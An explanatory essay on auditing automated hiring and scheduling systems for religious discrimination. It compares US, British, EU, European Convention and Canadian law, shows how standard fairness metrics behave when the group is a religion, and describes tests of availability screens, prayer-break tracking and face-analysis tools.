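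Tribunals use the test from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009) to decide which philosophical beliefs the Act protects. In that case, Tim Nicholson, a property company's head of sustainability, relied on his belief that people have a moral duty to act on climate change. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be a belief, not just an opinion based on current information. It must concern a weighty aspect of human life and have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights. American courts mostly consider only whether a belief is sincere and religious. The British test protects more secular beliefs, but it requires judges to evaluate their content, which is what Clarke fears.

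An individual believer can lose a claim of indirect discrimination because the law requires a disadvantage to a group. British Airways refused to let Eweida, a Christian check-in worker, wear a small cross over her uniform. The English courts rejected her claim in 2010 because she could not show that the rule disadvantaged Christians as a group. Nobody else among some 30,000 uniformed staff had complained about it.

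Eweida then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 9 of the Convention protects each person's freedom to manifest a religion, so she did not have to show that a group shared her disadvantage. She also did not have to prove that Christianity obliges anyone to wear a cross. In 2013 the court ruled that the British courts had given too much weight to the airline's corporate image. The airline already allowed turbans and hijabs, and there was no evidence that they had damaged its brand. On the same day, the court rejected the claim of a nurse, Chaplin, whose hospital had banned her crucifix on safety grounds. The court also decided that the freedom to find another job is only one factor in the balance, although its earlier decisions had tended to treat it as a complete answer to such complaints.

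The Strasbourg ruling influenced British courts but did not give workers a right to accommodation. Celestina Mba, a Christian care worker at a council children's home, refused Sunday shifts. The first tribunal to hear her case held it against her that Sunday rest was not a core part of Christianity. In 2013 the Court of Appeal called this a mistake, because the burden on her did not depend on how many other Christians shared her view. She still lost, because the council had no practical way to run the home unless she worked Sundays.

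EU law has the same structure. A 2000 directive bans direct and indirect discrimination at work on grounds of religion or belief, but requires reasonable accommodation only for disability. The main cases under it at the EU's Court of Justice, like Elauf's, concern headscarves. In one, Achbita was a receptionist at the Belgian branch of the security company G4S, which had an unwritten ban on visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The company put the ban in writing after she said she would start wearing a headscarf, and then dismissed her.

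In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that G4S's ban was not direct discrimination, because it covered every belief alike. The ban could be indirect discrimination, but a wish to appear neutral to customers is a legitimate aim, provided that the company pursues it consistently and limits the ban to staff whom customers see. The Belgian court also had to consider whether G4S could have offered Achbita a job out of customers' sight without extra burden. This resembles a duty to accommodate, but it requires even less of employers than *Hardison*, which required them to bear no more than a trivial cost.

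The Court tightened the test in 2021 in *WABE*, a joint ruling on cases involving a German childcare company and a chain of chemist's shops. The employer now has to prove a genuine need for neutrality, for example by showing that parents legitimately expect it or that the business would suffer harm without the policy. A ban limited to large or conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because it falls on the religions whose members wear such signs. National laws may protect workers further, as Germany's constitution does.

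Public employers have more freedom than private ones to restrict religious dress. In *Commune d'Ans* (2023), a Belgian municipality had banned its staff from wearing any sign of belief, including an office head who rarely met the public. The EU Court of Justice accepted that a public body may impose this strict neutrality on all its staff if it applies the ban consistently and goes no further than necessary. It added that another public body could equally choose to let its staff wear signs of belief. The court's rulings from after 2020 do not bind British courts, though its older ones still carry weight.

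An auditor who applied the American rule in the EU would therefore get the wrong answer. Abercrombie could not rely on a neutral dress code, but G4S could. After *Groff*, an American employer cannot refuse an accommodation because customers dislike a religion. A European employer cannot openly cite that dislike either, but may be able to rely on customers' wish for neutral staff. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice, and a program trained on customer ratings could not distinguish them.

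### Canada's middle course

Canada has an accommodation duty like the American one, and its courts made it a meaningful requirement earlier. A 1985 case concerned Theresa O'Malley, a saleswoman at Simpsons-Sears who had become a Seventh-day Adventist and could no longer work on Friday evenings and Saturdays. The store had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that discrimination does not require intent, and that an employer whose rule burdens a worker's religion must accommodate her up to the point of undue hardship.

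In 1992 the same court considered a case much like Hardison's. Renaud, a school caretaker and also an Adventist, could not work his Friday evening shift. The simplest solution required an exception to the union contract, and the union threatened to file a grievance. The Canadian judges declined to follow the American approach, reasoning that the word "undue" implies that an employer must accept some hardship. They found both the school board and the union liable. In Canada, a union contract is relevant but does not decide the question as it did in *Hardison*.

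Since 1999 Canadian courts have used one test for all grounds of discrimination, including religion. An employer must show that its standard serves a purpose connected to the job, that it adopted the standard in good faith, and that it could not accommodate the individual without undue hardship. If a standard fails this test, the employer may have to rewrite it, not just make an exception. The Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers federally regulated employers, lists health, safety and cost as the relevant hardships.

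| Regime | Who is protected | What triggers the duty | What excuses refusal | What evidence counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Title VII | Anyone with a sincere religious belief or practice, or with none | A conflict with a work rule, plus a request or a motive to avoid one | Substantial increased costs for that business; seniority rights | One person's case: the request, the motive, the costs and the alternatives |
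| Britain, Equality Act | Religion, a belief that passes the *Grainger* test, or the lack of either | No general duty; a claim arises when a rule disadvantages a group and the claimant | The rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim | Disadvantage to people who share the belief, and the employer's reasons |
| EU, 2000 directive | Religion or belief | No general duty; a claim arises when a rule disadvantages a group | A legitimate aim, including a genuine need for neutrality, that the employer pursues consistently | Disadvantage to the group, and proof of the need |
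| European Convention, Article 9 | Anyone with a serious and cogent conviction | A restriction on expressing it | A fair balance with other interests | One person's case |
| Canada | Anyone with a sincere religious belief or practice, or with none | A rule that burdens one person's religion | Undue hardship, chiefly health, safety and cost | One person's case, and the employer's efforts |

The last column of the table matters most to auditors. A British or EU claim against a neutral rule requires a comparison between groups, while an American or Canadian accommodation claim does not. The comparison is not always numerical, because a tribunal may accept testimony about what a faith's members do.

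### Employers who may prefer their own faith

In the US, Title VII exempts religious organisations from its ban on religious discrimination in employment, so an auditor who finds that a Catholic seminary hires mostly Catholics has not found a violation. The exemption extends to jobs with no religious content. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1987, in the case of a building engineer whom a non-profit gymnasium run by the Mormon church had dismissed because he did not qualify for a certificate of good standing in the church. The exemption covers only religion, so the gymnasium could not lawfully have dismissed him for his race.

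A separate constitutional rule, the *ministerial exception*, goes further. It bars discrimination claims on any ground, including race and age, by people who perform important religious functions. In 2020 the Court applied it to two teachers at Catholic primary schools who taught religion alongside other subjects.

British and EU law tie a religious employer's exemption more closely to the job than US law does. A British employer with a religious ethos may require staff to share its faith only if that is an occupational requirement, given the ethos and the nature of the work, and if applying it is proportionate. The EU Court of Justice took a similar position in 2018, after a German Protestant charity rejected Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, for a temporary post writing a report on racism. The court held that a national court must be able to check whether the post really called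 for a Protestant, and could not simply accept the charity's word. An auditor in Britain or the EU therefore needs a separate justification for each job with a faith requirement, such as chaplain or cleaner, while in the United States one exemption may cover both.

### Washington turns away from group statistics

Title VII also bans practices with a disparate impact on a religion, but the federal government is trying to stop enforcing that ban. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's disparate-impact rules were constitutional. On 4 June, before the department answered, she signed a new National Enforcement Plan, which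 The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* presents as part of the same retreat.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's disparate-impact rules are unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). Its main argument is that if unequal results can make an employer liable, the employer will look at the race of the people it selects and adjust its decisions, which is itself discrimination. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover hidden intent to discriminate.

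It would also make claims much harder to win. At trial, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office says that "business necessity" requires only that the practice be rational, convenient or helpful, and that courts should presume tests and background checks to be job-related.

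However, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, a statute the Office cannot repeal. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue on their own, and state laws still apply, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

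The incentive argument is also weaker for religion than for race, because an employer who does not know its workers' religions cannot easily balance its workforce by religion. The Office wrote almost entirely about race. *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a post on the law blog Religion Clause, says that lawyers seldom use the disparate-impact rules for religion, even though the rules cover it.

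The planned repeal of the 1978 selection guidelines would change even less. The guidelines define adverse impact by "race, sex, or ethnic group", which leaves out religion. The four-fifths rule was therefore never an official warning sign for gaps between religious groups, and an auditor who applies it to religion is extending it beyond its official use. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the Office called the guidelines' procedure for validating hiring criteria "incomprehensible".

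The number of EEOC lawsuits over religion rose in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The agency can retreat from disparate impact and sue more often over religion because *Abercrombie* classed a refusal to accommodate as disparate treatment. If Thomas's view had prevailed, a worker in Elauf's position would now have to rely on a disparate impact claim, which Washington wants to restrict. The employer's burden depends on how Nadia frames her complaint about the Friday rule. If she claims disparate impact, the Office would let the employer win by showing that Friday cover is helpful. If she asks for an exception and is refused, the employer has to prove substantial increased costs.

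### One refusal is enough

Suppose the warehouse adjusts its program until it interviews exactly half of the applicants from each faith, so the four-fifths ratio is 100%. Nadia is one of the 50 Faith B applicants whom the program rejected. She had told the employer that she prays on Friday afternoons and offered to work Sundays instead, and a manager replied that the company makes no exceptions. If she would otherwise have got the job, and the swap would have been only a small burden, the employer has probably broken Title VII. Interviewing her would have raised the Faith B rate from 50% to 51%, a change no statistical test would detect.

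Conversely, the gap between 50% and 35% in the original table might have nothing to do with anyone's observance. It would still need an explanation, but it would not show that the employer had refused an accommodation.

To find such refusals, an auditor has to read individual files to learn what each person asked for, which alternatives the employer considered, what it expected them to cost, and who made the decision. An absence of requests is not necessarily a good sign, since Elauf never made one. Rejections for availability or appearance are therefore worth reading even when nobody complained. If there are enough requests, the auditor can also compare how the employer responds to different faiths. An employer who excuses Christians from work on Sundays but refuses to excuse Muslims on Fridays may be committing disparate treatment. These records are sensitive because the days a person asks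 to have off often reveal their religion, and data protection law limits who may keep such information.

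## How standard fairness measures behave when the group is a religion

An auditor can't read every rejected application at an employer that screens 100,000 applicants a year, so the auditor uses group measures. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects to the common practice of defining these measures for "race or gender" as if the two were interchangeable. She accepts that some comparisons, such as pay gaps, work for almost any group, but thinks anyone who moves a method from one protected attribute to another should explain why it still works. For religion, that explanation differs by measure.

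### Demographic parity and the Saturday rule

Suppose 800 people from a comparison group and 200 members of a minority faith apply for a job. Everyone in the comparison group is free on Saturdays, but 30 members of the faith keep Saturday as a day of rest. The screening tool rejects anyone who is unavailable on Saturdays and selects 40% of the remaining applicants in each group. It therefore selects 320 people from the comparison group and 68 members of the faith. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths test even though the tool rejected all 30 applicants who keep Saturday as a day of rest.

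If the tool treats everyone else alike, the ratio is the share of the faith's members who can work on Saturdays. It drops below 0.8 only when more than 40 of the 200 members keep the Sabbath. So a rule that excludes Sabbath-keepers is least likely to fail the test in a faith where few members keep the Sabbath, and those few may have no one to join them in a complaint.

A significance test would not help much either, because a gap of six points or more would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the tool treated the two groups alike. An auditor who knew which people keep a Saturday Sabbath would have far stronger evidence, because if the tool had selected those 30 people at the normal 40% rate, the chance of it selecting none of them would be about one in 4.5 million.

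Later stages of hiring can completely hide a gap from an earlier one, for instance if interviewers favour the affected faith's remaining candidates and the final list comes out balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not defend a test that failed more Black candidates by showing that its promotions were balanced overall. An auditor should likewise compare rates at each step.

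Conditional parity, which here compares only the applicants who are free on Saturdays, would show no gap, because both groups then have a rate of 40%. Developers often decide whether such a comparison is fair by checking whether the variable behind it improves the predictions. Saturday availability would pass that test, because it predicts Saturday attendance extremely well. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) discusses surveys of 2,157 online workers, who judged a variable fair mostly on whether it was relevant, and mostly took "relevant" to mean that it made predictions more accurate. Regoli and colleagues point out that if every predictive variable were legitimate, hardly any indirect discrimination would be left.

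### Equalised odds, calibration and the "good employee"

Equalised odds and calibration compare a tool's decisions with a *label*, a record of who turned out to be suitable. Employers make labels from records such as attendance, length of service and managers' ratings, many of which already reflect a penalty for religious observance. Larry Hardison's record at the airline, for example, ends in a dismissal. A young Mormon who served as a missionary has a gap of 18 months or two years in his work history. Somebody who resigned when the rota moved to Friday afternoons looks like someone who does not stay in a job.

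Suppose half of each group in the example would do the work well, but the employer labels people "good employees" only if they also work Saturdays when asked.

| | Comparison group | Minority faith, free on Saturdays | Minority faith, keep Saturday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 800 | 170 | 30 |
| Would do the work well | 400 | 85 | 15 |
| Labelled "good employee" | 400 | 85 | 0 |
| Selected, all of them good workers | 320 | 68 | 0 |

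The tool selects 80% of the employees labelled good in both the comparison group (320 of 400) and the minority faith (68 of 85). It selects nobody who lacks the label, so equalised odds holds exactly when measured against the label. But the minority faith has 100 people who do good work, and the tool selects 68% of them, 12 percentage points less than in the comparison group.

Calibration also fails to reveal the problem. Suppose the tool gives a high score to the people it selects, a low score to the others who can work Saturdays, and zero to the 30 who cannot. In both groups, everyone with a high score is labelled a good employee, as is one in six of those with a low score. Nobody with a score of zero is. The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet half the people with a score of zero would do the work well. A more accurate tool would not help them, because it would only predict the label better.

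Sargeant and Magnusson offer a way to check the label itself. For each person, they compare the probability of the outcome that the employer has a legitimate interest in with the probability of the stand-in that it records. If the difference is larger for one protected group than for another, among people who are alike on legitimate factors, Sargeant and Magnusson consider the stand-in inappropriate and possibly discriminatory. In the table, the two probabilities are equal for everyone who is free on Saturdays and differ by 50 percentage points for the 30 people who are not. An auditor can make this comparison only with a second measure of the work, such as parcels packed per hour on shift.

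Using this label also involves a moral judgement. Heidari and colleagues show that equalised odds amounts to Rawlsian equality of opportunity only if we assume that everybody with the same label is equally accountable for it. Under that assumption, Jonah is as accountable for missing Saturdays as a colleague who overslept. The employer has in effect classed Sabbath observance as a matter of effort, probably without anybody discussing it.

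Error rates can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing a gap between religious groups that religion does not cause. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) discuss a court system that treats youth as evidence of violent crime. In one county the Christians tend to be younger than the Muslims, and in another, older. Innocent Christians will be wrongly convicted more often than innocent Muslims in the first county, and less often in the second. It would be odd to call the same system biased against Christians in one county and against Muslims in the other. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the system does not treat anyone differently because of religion, since a young Muslim would have been just as young if they had been Christian.

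Age differences between religions are often large. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, the median age was 51 for Christians and 27 for Muslims, so almost any tool that uses years of experience will produce a gap between religions. Di Bello and colleagues would look for a causal path from religion to the decision, but British law does not require one. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, a claimant does not have to prove why a rule puts the group at a disadvantage. A rule about experience could therefore be indirect discrimination against Muslims unless the employer can justify it, even though religion does not affect a person's age.

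Error rates can also be equal when there is open prejudice. In another of Di Bello and colleagues' examples, a jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, but prosecutors also charge Black people on weaker evidence. More of the Black defendants are then plainly innocent, which lowers the rate of wrongful convictions among them and offsets the jury's bias. In hiring, a recruiter might forward only outstanding Sikh candidates to a tool that marks Sikhs down. Those candidates would pass at the usual rate for good candidates despite the penalty.

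### The same person with another religion

*Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to define "similar". If the definition includes Saturday availability, Jonah and Jeff are not similar and the tool may treat them differently. If it leaves availability out, rejecting only Jonah is unfair.

Counterfactual fairness replaces the similar person with another version of the same one. Matt Kusner and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017, defined it roughly as follows:

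P(D = 1 with G set to g | X = x, G = g) = P(D = 1 with G set to g′ | X = x, G = g)

Here D = 1 is the favourable decision, X is the information the system has recorded about the person, and G is the person's group. The auditor changes the group from g to g′, along with everything about the person that this change would affect, and holds everything else fixed. When the group is a religion, people can reasonably disagree about what else should change.

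A hypothetical applicant, Nadia, cannot work on Friday afternoons, and a warehouse's program rejects anyone who can't. Her application is otherwise strong, and the warehouse closes on Sundays.

| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | Program's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her name, to Natalie | Her religion and her Friday prayers | Rejected |
| The box she ticks, to "Methodist" | Her name and her hours | Rejected |
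| Her observance: she is still Muslim but works on Fridays | Her name and the box | Interviewed |
| Her faith, with equal devotion: she is a Methodist who keeps Sundays free | Her skills | Interviewed |

An auditor who made only the first two changes would report that the program is counterfactually fair, while one who made either of the others would report that it is not, and both would be right about what they tested. Changing the name or the box can reveal direct discrimination, though a new name may also change the ethnicity that a reader infers. Changing the observance shows how Nadia's prayers disadvantage her, and so whether she needs an accommodation. In Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's terms, the box concerns holding a belief and the free Fridays concern expressing it.

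Few audits make the last change in the table, but it is the best test of whether a rule favours one faith over another. The devout Methodist gives up nothing to work at this warehouse, because its working week already fits her religion. Comparing Nadia with a Muslim who skips Friday prayers would not show this, and could make it seem that the only difficulty is how strictly Nadia practises.

It is easier to make sense of the same person having another religion than another race, because people do convert, sometimes in the middle of a job. Race affects where people live, how others treat them and much else from birth, so Di Bello and colleagues accept that changing a person's race would probably change other things about them too. Hardison was the same clerk with the same skills before and after he converted, and his Saturday shifts became a problem only afterwards. His employment record is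 therefore close to a real counterfactual, which no employment record could provide for race.

Comparisons of how people are treated before and after they convert are hard to generalise. People often convert when they marry, migrate or recover from a crisis, and any of these can affect their work. A convert may also follow the religion more strictly than someone born into it. A Methodist who becomes a Muslim at 35 keeps her surname, accent and school friends, so how employers treat her is weak evidence of how they treat women raised as Muslims.

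Conversion also complicates the causal diagrams that researchers use to calculate counterfactuals. These diagrams usually assume that nothing influences the protected attribute, which is reasonable for sex at birth. But a nurse may stop going to church because she works on Sundays, in which case her job has influenced her religion. Finally, Nadia could in principle give up her Friday prayers, so an employer might treat the counterfactual as advice to do so. Wachter rules out such a demand.

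### Where to draw the group

Suppose the comparison group consists of 500 Christians and 300 people with no religion, and that all 30 Sabbath-keepers belong to one strict denomination with 40 members among the applicants. The same decisions then give different results depending on how the 1,000 applicants are grouped.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
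| Everyone with a religion | 268 of 700 | 38% | 0.96 |
| The minority faith | 68 of 200 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Its strict denomination | 4 of 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| People who keep Saturday | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0 |

Regoli and colleagues describe the same problem with age, where a comparison of the under-30s with the over-60s may look fair while people aged 20 to 25 do badly. Because age has an order, an auditor can try narrower and narrower bands. Religion has no natural scale, and a denomination is more than a narrower version of a faith, since its members may be stricter than others of that faith about Saturdays and more relaxed about dress.

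People also disagree about who belongs to a religion. JFS, a Jewish state school in London, gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish. It turned away a boy who practised Judaism, because his mother had converted in a non-Orthodox synagogue. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was direct discrimination by ethnic origin, since the test depended on descent. An auditor who asked the boy his religion would have recorded him as Jewish, but one who used the Chief Rabbi's definition would not.

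Wang shows that the right way to treat categories outside the usual ones depends on the attribute. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Religion has cases of both kinds. A Sufi can be counted under both "Sufi" and "Muslim". A former Muslim with no religion belongs under "none" and would probably resent being counted under "Muslim", although a recruiter who sees his name may still assume he is Muslim.

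A fairness measure can improve just because people give up a religious practice to avoid rejection. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) models a bank whose lending decisions affect its customers' later credit scores, and searches for a lending policy that eventually makes the scores of two groups equal. The model assumes that nobody changes group and that each group's share of the population stays constant. When the groups are religious, the decisions might change the groups themselves. Suppose that 10 of the 30 Sabbath-keepers start working on Saturdays because they are tired of being rejected, and everyone applies again. The tool now selects 72 of the faith's 200 members, and the faith's selection rate rises from 34% to 36%. If all 30 did so, the rate would reach 40% and demographic parity would be perfect.

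### How many applicants an audit needs

The narrower the group, the fewer people it contains. Suppose members of a faith make up 1% of applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a fall in their selection rate from 40% to 30%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap (the *significance level*), and wants an 80% chance of noticing the gap if it exists (the *power*). The usual formula gives the number of members she needs:

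n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 99) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 167

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two selection rates vary by chance. The comparison group adds almost nothing to this variation because it is 99 times as large as the faith group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

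She therefore needs about 170 members of the faith, which means about 17,000 applicants. (Another common version of the formula gives about 180 members.) An audit comparing equal numbers of men and women could detect the same gap with about 700 applicants. In the 1,000-applicant example, the gap is only six points, and an employer would need about 3,100 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

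Testing many religions increases the sample an audit needs. If an auditor tests 12 faiths separately at the 5% level and none of them faces discrimination, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 12, which raises the requirement to about 290 members of each faith, or 29,000 applicants for a faith held by 1% of them. The number is higher still if some applicants decline to state their religion. An employer could combine several years of data, but the vendor may have replaced the model during that time and some applicants will have changed religion.

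A total exclusion is much easier to detect, provided the auditor knows who is observant. If a tool normally selects 40% of applicants, the probability that it would reject six Sabbath-keepers out of six by chance is under 5%. If 1% of applicants belong to a faith and 15% of those keep the Sabbath, an auditor would need about 4,000 applicants to find six Sabbath-keepers, far fewer than the 17,000 needed to detect the smaller gap across the whole faith. But if the tool only reduced Sabbath-keepers' chances from 40% to 30%, the auditor would need about 170 of them, and so more than 110,000 applicants. Few employers will have that many, so most audits of observance have to test the tool with invented applicants.

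### Measures worth keeping, and what courts decide instead

The measures remain useful for religion in modified forms.

| Measure | Form that suits religion | What it can help to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Rates by observance as well as affiliation, at every step of selection | Which rule causes a disadvantage |
| Conditional parity | Comparisons only on factors that religious practice does not affect | Whether skills explain a gap |
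| Equalised odds and calibration | Errors measured against a label that does not count religious absence | Whether the tool rejects good workers |
| Counterfactual fairness | Separate tests for name, affiliation, observance and equal devotion to another faith | Direct discrimination, or a need for accommodation |
| Four-fifths rule | A reason to investigate if the ratio is low, and no reassurance if it is high | Nothing by itself |

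Di Bello and colleagues propose that nobody should face a higher risk of a wrong decision because of a protected characteristic, and this principle is a good guide for error rates. In the example, a good worker who is free on Saturdays has a 20% risk of rejection, whatever their faith, while a good worker who keeps the Sabbath has a 100% risk. This 80-point difference measures the harm much better than the 12-point gap between the groups. Di Bello and colleagues defend the principle only for criminal trials and leave open whether it extends further, but nothing in this use seems specific to trials.

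Even in these forms, the measures do not match the legal tests. An auditor calculates them from the group, the applicant's other characteristics, the tool's score and the outcome. None of this data shows whether the employer could have swapped Nadia's shift, or at what cost, so the measures cannot settle an accommodation claim.

Sargeant and Magnusson explain that in Britain a rule can be indirect discrimination without harming every member of the group. Since 2024, people outside the group can also have a claim if the rule puts them at the same disadvantage. For example, an unbeliever who keeps the Sabbath because his parents did might now have a claim, even though an audit would list his religion as "none".

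In the United States, the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would require a worker claiming disparate impact to prove that the practice, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. She would also have to identify an equally effective alternative, according to the extracts in Religion Clause. A low ratio is not enough to prove either point, although the cause is clear for a Saturday rule. In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, also removed references in its hiring regulations to the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

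Most fairness measures also count any difference between groups as a fault, but accommodation law sometimes requires a difference. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a set of tests for language models, includes a question about whether an American employer must accommodate a baseball cap, a hijab or neither, and a model that treats the two alike gets it wrong.

The conflict is sharpest when an employer tries to correct a gap. Suppose the employer in the example wants to raise the faith's selection rate from 34% to 40%, which takes 12 more selections. A standard remedy is to lower the pass mark for that group. The tool would then select 80 of the 170 members who can work on Saturdays and still reject all 30 who cannot. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different religions on employment tests. In Britain such a preference would be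 direct discrimination, for which, as Lady Hale wrote in the JFS case, "the law admits of no defence". The employer could instead exempt the 30 Sabbath-keepers from the Saturday rule and select 40% of them, which also adds 12 people. Both remedies give the same result on demographic parity, with 80 of the 200 members selected.

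## Testing whether an automated system can accommodate religious practice

An employer can exempt Sabbath-keepers from a Saturday rule only if those workers can request an exemption and someone has the power to grant it. Workers often have no way to explain a religious need to software that ranks applications, builds rotas or times breaks, as they could to a manager. An auditor has to find where such a system affects religious practice, then test what happens to a person who needs an exception.

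### Schedules, breaks and gaps

The simplest case is an availability screen, which rejects or ranks applicants by the days they can work. Employers had such rules long before they used software to apply them. The EEOC's *Work Schedule Accommodation* (2025) gives a bus company's blanket availability rule for drivers as an example of a religious conflict.

A shift scheduler assigns people to shifts to cover expected demand cheaply, and its developer decides how to treat times that a worker has blocked. Nadia, for example, blocks Friday afternoons for prayer. If the block is absolute, she always has them off. If the program can override it for a penalty, she has them off in quiet weeks but loses them in December. A less visible harm is that a program that favours flexible workers could give her fewer hours. An auditor can test for this by running a busy month twice, once with her Friday afternoons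 blocked and once with her Tuesday afternoons blocked. The difference in hours is what she loses because her day of prayer is a busy one.

Productivity trackers can penalise workers for praying even when the employer permits it. In May 2019 Muslim Advocates filed charges with the EEOC for three Somali American women at Amazon's warehouse in Shakopee, Minnesota, according to Religion News Service's *On Prime Day, Muslim workers and activists are organizing against Amazon* (2019). The women said that pressure to meet quotas made them worry about taking breaks to pray, and Amazon replied that it pays for prayer breaks shorter than 20 minutes (Fox Business' *3 Amazon workers in Minnesota file discrimination complaint*). LaborPress reported a quota of 240 boxes an hour and said a night worker complained that breaks slowed her rate and put her at risk of dismissal.

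Even when a prayer break is paid, its minutes can still count against the worker's rate. Suppose a packer has 600 minutes of work in a shift and prays twice, for eight minutes each time. At the quota's pace of four boxes a minute, she packs 2,336 boxes in the other 584 minutes. Her rate is 240 boxes an hour if the tracker leaves out the prayers. If it counts them as idle time, her rate is 234, and she misses the quota even though she packed at the required pace. The Shakopee complaints were about the quota, so an auditor would need the tracker's formula to know which calculation Amazon used.

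American law gives prayer breaks some protection, depending on the work. In a hypothetical case from the EEOC's guidance, a worker named Rashid prays five times a day and asks to rearrange his breaks. His employer must agree, because he needs no more than the 30 minutes of break time it already allows and can still do his job. The EEOC's *Examples of Failure to Provide Religious Accommodations* (2024) reports that JBS Swift, a meat processor, agreed to pay up to $5.5 million after about 300 Muslim employees alleged that it had prevented them from praying and harassed them for praying during scheduled breaks.

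Employers with production lines have had more success in court. Meyer's *Court: Company Doesn't Have to Allow Mass Unscheduled Prayer Breaks* (2013) describes a case in which JBS argued that it could not safely release 200 people within ten minutes of sunset. The court agreed, but it applied the pre-*Groff* standard, which was easier for employers to meet. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Mercedes-Benz, which had told an assembly-line worker to pray only during scheduled breaks. The court held that he had not shown a sufficient change in the terms of his employment (Bloomberg Law's *Mercedes-Benz Beats Muslim Employee’s Prayer-Break Bias Suit* (2025)). Software could make some of these conflicts easier to solve, because sunset moves by a minute or two a day and scheduling software can adjust for that far more easily than a person updating a paper rota.

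Tools that mark down career gaps affect missionaries, pilgrims and people who have left a religious order. An auditor can submit three versions of the same CV, which present the same two years as a religious mission, as unpaid work for a secular charity, or as an unexplained gap. If the tool scores the mission below the charity work, the mission's religious content has lowered the score. Even if it scores all three the same, the tool may still disadvantage members of a faith that expects young people to serve.

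### Headscarves, turbans and beards on camera

Some hiring tools analyse video or photographs. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested one, made by the Munich company Retorio, by filming the same actress in different outfits. The tool rated her as much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf, according to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*. Retorio replied that such factors count in an ordinary interview too. The change was in her favour, but it shows that the tool reacted to the headscarf. A test with one actress cannot show whether a headscarf would help or hurt other women.

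Larger tests have mostly left out religious dress. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (*StylisticBias*, 2026) generated 500 faces, edited one feature at a time, and asked six image-reading models to choose between descriptions such as "competent" and "incompetent". A full beard raised the share of favourable choices by 7.5 percentage points on average. The gain was smallest, at 6.5 points, for faces generated as Middle Eastern. The researchers also generated faces in headscarves, but reported headwear results only for caps and beanies, which made almost no difference.

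Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, gave eight models 1,505 photographs of real faces, with questions about hiring, law enforcement and health care. For many questions the only sound answer was "cannot tell", since a face does not show whether somebody is qualified. The weakest model gave some other answer 99% of the time. This rate differed by only 0.7 points between groups, so an audit that only compared groups would have passed the model. The groups were defined by gender, race and age, but the test would work equally well for people wearing turbans. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) has an example of what it might catch. Given a picture of a man in a turban and a list of occupations, one model chose "criminal" and gave the turban's supposed link to gangs as its reason, while another chose "homemaker".

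Face recognition raises a different problem, since the software has to match a person to an earlier photograph. Standards for identity photographs already make exceptions for religious head coverings, but *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) reported no investigations of how head coverings affect recognition. It predicted that a scarf over the hair would hardly matter, but that one covering the cheeks or eyebrows, or casting a shadow on the face, could. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) later tested an international standard's quality measures for bias by age, gender and skin tone, but not religion. A paper on a door-entry system, *Two-Factor Authentication Smart Entryway Using Modified LBPH Algorithm* (2025), does compare people with and without head coverings. The system's recognition confidence was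 51% for one user without a covering and 45% for one with a covering, but the test had only three users, and the third scored 34%.

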